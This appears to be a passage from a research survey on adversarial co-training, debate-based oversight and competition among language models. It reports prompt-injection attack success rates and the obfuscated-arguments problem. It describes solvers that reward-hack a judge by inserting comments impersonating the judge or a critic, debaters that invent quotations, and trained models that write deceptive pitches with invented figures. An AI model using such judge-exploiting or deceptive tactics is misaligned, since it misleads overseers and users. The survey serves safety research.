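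Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model under four arrangements. Those that included old opponents all used the same total share of them. The second and third columns of the table come from 1,187 test cases with adaptive attacks. The last column gives each trained attacker's success rate against the original model.

| Old opponents | Attack success | Task completed safely | Attacker's success against original model |
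|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| Old attackers for the defender | 28.0% | 52.2% | 58.2% |
| Old defenders for the attacker | 27.6% | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Both | 26.4% | 54.1% | 65.7% |

Old opponents helped on every measure, but the defender's gains were small. Adding only old attackers, roughly as ARLAS does, prevented just six more successful attacks than using no old opponents. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the evaluation three times, the average attack success rate was 28.1% with no old opponents and 25.8% with both kinds, so the difference between those two models is probably real. However, they trained each arrangement only once, and another run might have changed how the arrangements ranked.

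Training against old defenders helped the attacker more than training against old attackers helped the defender. This suggests that forgetting was not the defender's main problem in these runs, and that the larger benefit of a varied population was a stronger attacker. The GPT-Red experiments are consistent with this, since training against several defenders kept the attacker from relying on one kind of attack.

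CoER's training record also shows why relative scores mislead. Against one frozen attacker, the trained defender allowed 25.8% of attacks to succeed, compared with 41.3% for the original model. Yet its average reward fell from 0.30 in the first quarter of co-training to 0.19 in the last, because its opponents improved faster than it did.

The final CoER model allowed 0.2% of these attacks and completed 76.2% of tasks safely, up from 54.8% after co-training alone. The improvement came from an extra stage in which the defender imitated examples of two stronger models completing tasks safely under attack. The original model, trained on the same examples without co-training, allowed 6.0% of attacks. Imitation therefore accounts for most of the reduction, although co-training added to it.

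The frozen attacker in this test came from the same co-training run, and related attackers had helped produce the examples. On AgentLAB, an outside benchmark where GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, co-training lowered the success rate from 37.4% to 15.8%, while the imitation stage lowered it to 14.1%. The near-perfect result against familiar attackers is thus partly due to overspecialisation, which varied opponents from a single run did not prevent.

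## Debate trained by self-play

In the contests described so far, a program or a classifier can usually recognize a good outcome. It is harder to judge whether a long proof is correct or whether a plan has a hidden flaw. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that a contest between two models could help a judge answer questions like these.

### The rules and the central claim

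In the simplest version, two copies of a model see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a judge, who may know much less than either debater, picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. After training, developers can skip the debate and use just the opening answer.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a debater who lies usually loses. Irving and colleagues hope that, as a result, both debaters will tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium. The debaters choose their own answers and may agree, so the rules don't force anyone to defend a falsehood. A debater can win by exposing a single flaw, without replying to everything the other side said.

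Suppose the question is why the captain in a short story turned his ship around. Both debaters have read the story, but the judge sees only the lines they quote. The first debater answers that the captain feared a storm, and quotes a sentence about the barometer falling since noon. The second answers that a sailor needed a surgeon, and quotes the captain: "The storm will pass south of us, but Ortega won't last the night." This line supports the second answer and refutes the first. The first debater could reply that the captain was hiding his fear, but would need a passage to support that. The second debater could then look for a passage that contradicts it.

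Without the second debater, the judge would have heard only about the barometer. The method still fails if that debater overlooks the captain's line or the judge doesn't see why it matters.

### What optimal play could settle

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer questions in the class P. If a model proposes a solution and H only checks it, the two can answer questions in the larger class NP. With a debate of polynomially many steps, H can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

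The proof uses the fact that any such question q can be written in the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, the first debater can open with a statement that leaves it an answer to any reply the opponent makes, and so on, until H accepts. There are enormously many possible debates, but if both players are perfect, H needs to see only one to reach the right verdict.

For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2^100. The first debater states a total and a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and the opponent picks one that is. The first debater then splits that half in the same way. After 100 splits only one number is left, and the judge can quickly test whether it is prime. The judge's only other task is to check that each pair of counts adds up to the count that was split.

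The theorem assumes optimal play, which in this example means the opponent always knows which half contains the error. Knowing that could take as much computation as counting the primes. The theorem also assumes a judge that applies H without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave open whether people are good enough judges.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one small experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, the judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly. In the debate, an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit at the start. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. Both players searched for good moves but did not learn, so the experiment tested the rules of the game and not the effect of training.

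### Training a model to win debates

Early attempts to train debaters had little success. Anthropic (2023) described a design in which the debaters learn through self-play and the judge learns from questions with known answers. Arnesen, Rein and Michael later reported that it produced no significant gain in accuracy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results without training, by sampling several arguments and keeping those a judge found most persuasive. Debate helped the judge more as the debaters became more capable, though the trend was unclear for the strongest models.

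Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. But that judge was unusually easy to persuade and agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) addressed this weakness in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used difficult multiple-choice questions about short stories from the QuALITY dataset. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one, so, unlike in the original proposal, one side always had to argue for a falsehood. The judge saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater wrote an opening speech without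 seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both.

The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Before fine-tuning, it had agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although only half of them were right. The judge was not updated while the debaters trained.

The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They first imitated debates by people and by GPT-4. Then, in self-play, the debater being trained wrote two alternative opening speeches and two alternative second speeches for each opening, giving four versions of the debate. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in that debater's side across the versions that contained it.

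Arnesen and colleagues trained on pairs of alternative speeches with a modified form of DPO. Ordinary DPO records only which of the two speeches is better. Their version also uses the size of the difference, by setting a target probability that the first is better:

target = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

If the judge's confidence is 0.7 after one speech and 0.6 after the other, the target is 67%. If it is 0.9 and 0.4, the target is 97%. Each of the two rounds of self-play added 7,512 pairs to the training data. The final training run used the pairs from both rounds but started again from the model trained only by imitation.

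The table compares the models before and after self-play on 433 test questions. The debater's win rate comes from a tournament between versions saved during training, in which each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides. Judge accuracy comes from debates between copies of the same version.

| Measure | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Debater's win rate | 31% | 67% |
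| Judge accuracy with debate | Starting level | 4 points higher |
| Consultant's win rate | 36% | 50% or 52% |
| Judge accuracy with consultancy | Starting level | No clear change |

The paper gives both figures for the trained consultant.

### Why a large gain in wins became a small gain in accuracy

The debater's win rate more than doubled, but it is a form of relative fitness, while the purpose of debate is to make the judge more accurate. A simple model shows how the two can come apart. Suppose each debater has a persuasive skill s, and the correct answer is easier to defend by an amount t. Then

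log-odds that the correct side wins = s(correct side) − s(wrong side) + t

When a model debates a copy of itself, both sides are equally skilled, so the judge's accuracy depends only on how much easier it is to defend the truth than the falsehood. A model could become far more persuasive and beat all its earlier versions without making the judge any more accurate. Training helps the judge only if it increases the advantage of defending the truth.

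The trained debater beat the imitation-only model 82.5% of the time, but the judge's accuracy rose by only 4 points, so much of what the debater learned probably helped it argue for the wrong answer as well as the right one. The gain in accuracy is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶), and it came without rewarding the debaters for accuracy.

Training may have helped because the debaters learned to provide more evidence. After self-play, their speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The consultants seemed to quote less, though that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in the consultants' second speeches repeated their first. Across the saved versions, win rates with the training judge and with an unmodified GPT-4o were more closely correlated for debaters (0.98) than for consultants (0.51). This suggests that the debaters did not learn tricks that worked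 only on the training judge, though both judges are OpenAI models and may share weaknesses.

Refutation seems to have contributed very little, although the original proposal relies on it. Arnesen and colleagues tested this by varying how the judge saw the consultants' speeches. The figures are averages over all saved versions.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
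| Two opposing consultants, judged together | 75% |
| Two debaters who could reply to each other | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from the judge hearing both sides. Debates with only opening speeches were as accurate as debates with replies. In the example of the ship, the second debater would already quote the captain in the opening speech, so the judge could compare the two quotations without replies. These results support debate as a way to get evidence from both sides, but they give little indication of whether lies are harder to defend once the argument continues.

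### When the judge can see everything

The judge in that experiment had less information than the debaters. A judge that sees the whole problem may benefit less from debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, without training the models. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

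Judges reached better verdicts with debate than with consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither was true in the other two pairings, where judges often repeated the critic's objection without testing it. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Still, the result suggests testing for both conditions before using debate as a training reward.

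Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used reinforcement learning to update all the weights of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, which was much more capable than the one in the earlier experiment. The model solved competition-style mathematics problems itself instead of defending an assigned answer. They also measured the accuracy of its solutions, which matters more than the judge's accuracy if developers plan to use the model without a debate.

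The same model played a solver and a critic. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic wrote a critique of it. A frozen, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged the solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favored the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Neither the judge nor the training algorithm had access to the correct answers. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained one solver on the judge's verdicts without a critic and another on the correct answers.

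| Training reward | Best accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The difference was larger later in training. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as it learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its best level, which matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

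The comparison with the solver that had no critic isn't entirely fair. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly would also take longer to exploit its judge. A second experiment gives better evidence that the debate itself helped, because both formats it compared presumably used the reduced learning rate. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning, the judge kept more of its accuracy if the solver could answer the critique than if it couldn't, and the solver was more accurate too.

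The solver was also instructed to give wrong answers, but training overrode this instruction, apparently because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win. The same thing happened without a critic, so the result shows that the judge usually rewarded correct mathematics. It is not evidence that debate makes lying harder than telling the truth.

### Does the critic have to learn?

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues replaced the learning critic with frozen models and did no better than with no critic. They conclude that the critic must train alongside the solver. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment found no such need when it simulated training by selecting among model outputs. Its models wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers increased the pressure on the solver or the critic by favoring the solutions or critiques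 that the judge scored highest.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting stronger critiques produced no further measurable gain in accuracy. The main tests covered only 28 problems across three subjects. Selection can choose only among solutions the model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually teach a solver a new habit that fools a frozen critic on every problem. A critic that keeps learning may therefore matter only in longer training, which would explain both results, but neither group tested this directly.

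### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent could always find the mistake. Beth Barnes described in 2020 how a dishonest debater might prevent this, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras set out an idealized version in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The objection runs as follows:

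1. A dishonest debater supports a false answer with q smaller claims that would together prove it.
2. Exactly one of those claims is false.
3. Neither debater has enough computing power to find out which one.
4. The debate can examine only one claim, and the honest debater has to choose it.
5. The honest debater can therefore only guess, and finds the false claim with probability 1/q.

When an argument contains 1,000 claims, the dishonest debater wins 99.9% of the time, and training rewards it for producing more such arguments. The judge could reject all arguments of this kind, but that would include honest ones.

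An example with prime numbers shows that the third premise can hold. Suppose a very large number is the product of two different primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and there is no known fast method of finding them. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and say that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows that the number isn't prime but can't say which claim is wrong, and the dishonest debater can make the argument without knowing either.

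The objection shows that the complexity theorem may not apply to debaters with limited computing power. It does not contradict the theorem, because an optimal player could factor the number. An earlier protocol, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), partly solves this problem. It gives the side arguing for the correct answer a higher expected payoff even when that side has limited computing time, but only for questions where that side can construct its argument within that time.

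The evidence for obfuscation in trained language models is much weaker than the theoretical case for it. Neither Arnesen et al. nor Kenton et al. tested for it, and Arnesen et al. acknowledge that stronger debaters might learn it.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras respond by changing what the honest side has to do. A prover divides its answer into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true instead of having to identify the false one. The prover then chooses one claim for further debate and is rewarded if it shows that the estimator's probability was wrong.

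In the example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%, which implies that about one range contains a factor and so fits its belief that the number isn't prime. The prover would like to choose a claim on which the estimator is badly wrong. But because the prover can't find the false claim either, whichever one it picks is true about 99.9% of the time, which matches the estimator's probability.

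Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, summarize the conditions for the theoretical guarantee:

- The prover can break the answer down, in a manageable number of steps, into claims that a trusted verifier can check.
- The argument is stable, so small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the probability of the whole.
- The estimator responds as well as possible to the prover's strategy.

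If these hold, the expected reward is positive for an honest prover with a valid argument and negative for a dishonest prover facing a well-calibrated estimator.

The stability condition protects the judge from some misleading arguments, but it also rules out some honest ones. If the number really were prime, an honest prover still couldn't rely on the list of 1,000 ranges, because a single false claim would overturn the whole argument. If each claim had a 99.9% chance of being true and the claims were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be only about 37%. The prover would need a different proof, and for some true answers it may not find a stable one.

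Guan and Hou also tried to train a prover and an estimator, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and questions from QuALITY. Neither side learned reliably. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the smallest prover's behaviour barely changed. They conclude that incentives that work at equilibrium don't necessarily produce good behaviour through gradient training, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure.

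That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The prover hardly changed, so the experiment can't show where its incentives would eventually lead. The models also struggled to break a question into related claims, and Guan and Hou list model size and short debates among the limitations. They did not test obfuscated arguments, which are the main problem the protocol is meant to solve.

### Judge exploitation, lopsided games and cycling

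Judge exploitation is the best-documented failure in debate training. A zero-sum reward doesn't prevent it, because both debaters can adopt the same persuasive habits and still each win half of their debates. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won on almost every problem. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations even under a word limit, and the solver used capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals.

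Kenton and colleagues say that, with current models and protocols, debaters will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced in their main experiments, but such limits also prevent a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. In similar work on mathematics in 2026, Wells and colleagues found that their solver became more accurate even as the critic learned to persuade the judge with false objections, so an accurate solver doesn't prove that the debate was honest.

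Systematic errors by a judge could let dishonest debaters win, and a varied panel of judges may reduce this risk, according to a result cited in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). A panel would help less if its members shared the same errors, as safety classifiers may.

The critic's near-total success without a word limit is also a case of disengagement. The rules can favor one role even when nobody exploits the judge. In the six-pixel version of Irving and colleagues' game, when the liar did not have to commit to a digit, the honest player won 81.5% of games moving second and 67.4% moving first. When the liar had to commit in advance, the gap was smaller, with the honest player winning 90.4% moving second and 87.4% moving first.

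Researchers have looked less closely for cycling, in which styles of argument beat one another in a loop, as in the intransitive preferences discussed earlier. Arnesen and colleagues converted their tournament results into Elo ratings, which give each debater a single score and so can't represent a loop. Kenton and colleagues played solvers and critics from different stages of training against each other and saw no clear cycling. The solver improved until about 40% of the way through the run, and the critic until about 25%. But each version met only opponents from within 5% of the run on either side, so a slow cycle might not have shown up. The solver's accuracy on held-out problems rose over the same early period, which is some evidence of real improvement, since cycling alone would not cause a lasting rise.

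Forgetting remains a theoretical concern. In 2018, Irving and colleagues warned that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments because they no longer met any, and then lose to a debater that started lying again. Testing for this would require saving dishonest debaters from early in training and playing them against the final model. Kenton and colleagues' experiment matched neighbouring versions instead, so it did not test for forgetting.

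## Models competing for the approval of an audience

Sellers, political candidates and social-media accounts compete for an audience, but unlike debaters, they often address it separately, so the audience may never hear a rival answer a false claim. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win simulated contests of this kind and found that success usually came with more deceptive or harmful text.

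### How a winning pitch becomes training data

Each contest starts from a real document: an Amazon description of an electronic product, a congressional candidate's biography or a news article. The model reasons privately and then writes a sales pitch, a campaign speech or a social-media post. Its instructions are to be persuasive but stay faithful to the document. The two competing texts are samples from the same model for the same document, so both pitches describe the same product and both speeches promote the same candidate. The audience's instructions, however, refer to two products or two candidates.

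The audience is 20 personas, all played by GPT-4o-mini. They come from a dataset of short character biographies, including those of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each persona reads both messages without seeing the original document, writes down its thoughts and picks one of the messages.

El and Zou train models on these choices in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to produce the message that most personas picked, along with the reasoning behind it, and discards the other message. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what the 20 personas thought. El and Zou applied both methods to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 documents for training in each setting and another 1,024 for testing.

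This is self-play only in a weak sense. Samples from one model compete, but the audience doesn't learn and there is only one round, so neither competitor faces an improved opponent.

### What the models gained and what changed in their text

To measure success, El and Zou had the audience choose between messages from the trained model and messages from the original, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. To measure harm, they had GPT-4o check every test message. It looked for unfair or deceptive practices in sales messages, charged populist phrases such as "take back" in election messages, and encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts in social media messages. In election and social media messages, it also looked for figures that were not in the prompt, which El and Zou call disinformation. All numbers in the table are percentages.

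| Setting and measure | Qwen: original | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Llama: original | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate | 50.0 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Sales: deceptive pitches | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Elections: win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Elections: invented figures | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
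| Elections: populist language | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Social media: win rate | 50.0 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Social media: invented figures | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The largest change was in Qwen's social-media posts. In one post, the trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, while the toll in the article was at least 78. In a sales example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

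In two cases, deception and success did not rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but hardly won more often, and Llama's posts won more often while containing fewer invented figures.

The paper's headline percentages make the harms look larger than the table does. The "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is an increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. The abstract pairs it with a 6.3-point gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method, under which deception rose by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract takes the gain in votes from Llama and the harms from Qwen. Only the social-media figures come from a single model and method.

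If each message counts as an independent observation, the increases in Qwen's invented figures on social media are three to four standard errors, and no other increase in the table reaches two. El and Zou report small standard deviations, but they calculated these by repeating GPT-4o's check, not the training. Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, which is more persuasive, though the combinations overlap because several measures come from the same messages.

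El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Average gains in win rate were about as large as before or larger. El and Zou acknowledge that the harm depended on the audience. Populist language again increased in every case, by 14% to 25%, and so did deceptive pitches, by 6% to 47%. But invented figures in election speeches did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by an average of 5.7%.

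Thirty-eight people also judged one set of sales pitches and chose the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so training made its pitches more persuasive to people as well as to GPT-4o-mini. The survey did not measure deception. Like GPT-4o-mini, the participants chose between two pitches without seeing the original description.

### Would it happen without a rival?

El and Zou chose a simulated audience as the judge. It can't tell a true detail from an invented one, so it rewards whichever sounds better. A model could learn to exploit this weakness even without a competitor.

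Suppose a share p of a model's pitches contain an invented feature, and such pitches win a share w of their contests against random pitches from the same model. Each contest has two entrants and one winner, so the feature's share among the winners is

2 · p · w

If 2% of pitches contain an invented feature and those pitches win 60% of the time, 2.4% of winning pitches will contain one. The result would be the same if customers rated each pitch alone, as long as the higher-rated pitch won just as often. In this setup, the rival may only be a way to measure how appealing a pitch is.

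The formula also implies that one round of selection can at most double a trait's share, if the model copies the winners' mix exactly. Qwen's rate of invented figures on social media more than doubled under both methods. Sampling error might explain the excess, but fine-tuning could also have made the model more likely to depart from its sources, regardless of which messages won. Qwen's sales results also suggest this, since deception increased with almost no gain in wins.

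Two controls would separate these explanations:

- **A random winner.** The model trains on one message from each pair, chosen by a coin toss. Any harm that appears comes from the fine-tuning itself.
- **No rival.** Each customer sees one pitch and says how likely they are to buy, and the model trains on the higher-rated pitch of each pair. Any further harm comes from exploiting the judge. Only harm beyond this level would be due to the rivalry.

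El and Zou report neither control, and nobody seems to have published the second one for models trained on an audience's choices. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) comes closest. It compares how each of 12 frontier models behaves among competitors with how it behaves alone. None of the models was trained for competitive success, so the comparison can show whether rivals change a model's behaviour, but not how selection changes it.

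Rivalry itself could still push sellers to exaggerate. If a customer buys anything that scores above 7 for appeal, an honest pitch that scores 8 would make the sale when it is alone, but would lose to an exaggerated one that scores 9. The honest seller then has a reason to exaggerate too, and the other seller has a reason to go further. This is an effect of relative fitness, because the honest pitch fails without having changed. But the escalation needs several rounds and competitors that keep learning, so El and Zou's single round could not test the "race to the bottom" they warn about.

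Research on bargaining offers some support for the wider concern. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained buyers and sellers by reinforcement learning to increase their own gains. Both roles became stronger at bargaining but less honest, even though nothing rewarded deception and the training penalized drift from the original model. Their language stayed bland, but their offers moved past the point at which the other side should have walked away. However, these models exploited their counterparts directly, rather than competing for a third party's approval as El and Zou's models do.

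Lying more often does not always win more often. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid against each other for a client's business. Instructions that allowed deception made lies more frequent, but the stronger models without built-in reasoning won 66% of the time under those instructions, compared with 80% when the instructions didn't mention deception.

### When no one can object

Suppose an invented feature raises a pitch's chance of winning by b. Someone exposes it with probability e, and exposure lowers the chance of winning by c. The invention pays when

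b > e · c

The customers in El and Zou's experiment see neither the product description nor a reply to the sales pitch, so a lie has almost no chance of being exposed, and selection favors it even if it is only slightly useful. An opponent in a debate would raise that chance, because it gains by exposing the lie.

In El and Zou's contests, the writers neither reply to each other nor disagree. The lack of disagreement may matter more, since the judge in Arnesen and colleagues' debates benefited mainly from seeing both sides. El and Zou's writers both promote the same product, so neither gains by pointing out that the description never mentions silicone.

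It would be easy to let each writer see the rival's pitch and the product description and then respond. This should help against invented facts, but less against populist language, which need not contain a false claim. Rivals might also make false accusations, as some critics did in debate training. Another option is to give the audience more information. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the harm.

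*Toolflation* (2026) makes the harm from a misleading claim measurable. Seller agents, given a neutral instruction, rewrite the descriptions of real data-gathering tools, and buyer agents choose a tool from the descriptions alone. The experimenters ran every tool beforehand, so they know whether the chosen tool would have answered the buyer's question.

### Does selection favour whatever wins?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a much broader claim about competition. He argues that the most influential AI systems of the future will probably be selfish, whatever their designers wanted. By selfish, he means behaving in ways that spread a system's own information at others' expense, with or without any intention to do so. The argument has five main premises:

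1. Natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, whose later members resemble earlier ones, and whose variants spread at different rates.
2. AI systems meet these conditions, because developers build many kinds, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that succeed.
3. Selection tends to favor selfish behaviour. For example, an agent whose rule is to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one whose rule is never to break it.
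4. The mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature, such as kinship and returned favors, would not protect people. AIs would have little in common with humans and would eventually need little from them.
5. Competition among companies and militaries weakens the safety measures that could otherwise hold selection back.

El and Zou's experiment meets the first two premises on a small scale. The samples vary, and the trained model resembles the winners, while the losers have no influence on it. The experiment also gives some support to one of Hendrycks's examples for the third premise, that a system can spread by only appearing useful. Instructing a model to stay truthful evidently has limited effect when winning doesn't depend on obeying. But none of these models gained power or made itself harder to shut down, and Llama's posts became more faithful to their sources, at least in their figures,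 while winning more often. The experiment doesn't bear on the fourth premise.

The main objection is that designers choose what to select for. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry grants that Darwinian selection produces selfish and aggressive creatures as readily in software as in biology, but he disputes that AI development is Darwinian selection. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* he expects that they could select AIs for helpfulness in the same way, even in a highly competitive race.

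Hendrycks replies that competition limits designers' choices. A developer who selects against selfishness may lose to one who doesn't, and a capable agent might behave well only while someone is testing it. He says that selecting a system to be competitive is easily interpreted as natural selection, and on that view nearly all industrial AI development counts as natural selection.

This broad definition makes the second premise easier to accept but the third harder. Dog breeders also compete, and their customers want dogs that don't bite. Competition favors a harmful trait when the buyer can't detect it or the harm falls on someone else. El and Zou's audience could not detect an invented feature, so their result shows the effect of competition under a poor criterion, not under a good one.

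El and Zou had the control that Boudry and Friederich describe and could have used it to protect honesty by removing every unfaithful message before training, but they did not. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested a similar approach with customer-service agents. Training on answers selected for honesty significantly reduced deception, while training that favored the company did not significantly increase it. The experiment used only a few open models and had no rival companies, so it does not answer Hendrycks's reply, and a developer might still drop an honesty filter that reduced its sales.

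Someone other than the competing developer can also impose the restriction. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's election task for GPT-4o-mini but accepted their sales and social media tasks.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) presents a theory in which competition can benefit the user. A user who consults several imperfectly aligned models may do as well as with one perfectly aligned model, provided that the user's interests are close to some weighted average of the providers' interests. For example, if the user cares equally about price and quality, one provider that cares only about price and another that cares only about quality would meet this condition. If the user cares only about accuracy, two providers that both gain by exaggerating would not meet it, and El and Zou's competitors are much closer to this second case.

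## Testing co-trained defenders with attackers they have not met

Most safety results so far come from the groups that built each method, and many of their tests use attackers from the same training run as the defender. The board game Go shows what such tests can miss. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far above human level. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained an adversary solely to beat it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the adversary won 97% of its games.

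The adversary is otherwise a weak Go player. It wins by leading KataGo to misjudge a group of stones that forms a ring, a mistake novices can easily learn to avoid. Tseng and colleagues call this a cyclic attack because of the ring, not because the adversary cycles between strategies. KataGo plays at a superhuman level when it examines about 64 continuations, or "visits", before each move, but it lost these games even with 4,096.

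### Why the training curve is not enough

KataGo's self-play games did not reveal the problem, presumably because copies of KataGo don't set this trap for each other. In safety training, the curve is even harder to interpret because the attacker also changes.

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a population of attackers, which conceal vulnerabilities in code changes, against a population of reviewers, which look for them. Both sides improved a great deal, even though the attackers' evasion rate against the current reviewers averaged 14% and showed no significant trend. Against the reviewers from the start of the run, the evasion rate rose from 19% to 37%. The reviewers' accuracy against the original attackers rose from 62% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%.

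### The most an attacker could gain

Exploitability measures how much an opponent could gain by preparing for one particular player. Let u(A, D) again be the attacker's payoff, and let A\* and D\* be the strategies at a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game,

exploitability(D) = max over A of u(A, D) − u(A\*, D\*)

The best response to D is the attacker that achieves the maximum. In the earlier example with three disguises and one guard, a defender that never changes its guard has an exploitability of 33 percentage points, the gap between 100% and the equilibrium rate of 67%. A defender that picks its guard at random has an exploitability of zero, but two thirds of attacks still get through. The worst-case success rate is therefore more informative for safety than exploitability.

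Nobody can calculate that worst case for a large language model, because there are far too many possible attackers. Researchers can test only some of them, so the highest success rate they find is a lower bound on the worst case. If an attack succeeds 40% of the time, the worst case is at least 40%. If an attack always fails, other attacks may still succeed. The number of attempts also matters, since an attacker with more attempts can always do at least as well as one with fewer.

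### Four tests and their blind spots

A fixed benchmark gives every model the same prompts, which allows comparisons between models and over time, but the prompts don't adapt to the defender. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with no added protection. The fixed prompt injections in AgentDojo succeeded 0.1% and 0.2% of the time. On the paper's own benchmark, where the attacker adapts to what the agent does, the rates were 66.3% and 73.9%. That attacker also had five attempts and could alter the user's message, so adaptation explains only part of the gap. *FORK* cites several papers in which adaptive attacks broke defences that had withstood fixed ones, including *The Attacker Moves Second* (Milad Nasr and colleagues, 2025).

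A checkpoint tournament matches attackers and defenders saved at different stages of one run. It can reveal cycling and forgetting if the stages are far enough apart, but it can't include attacks that no attacker in the run found.

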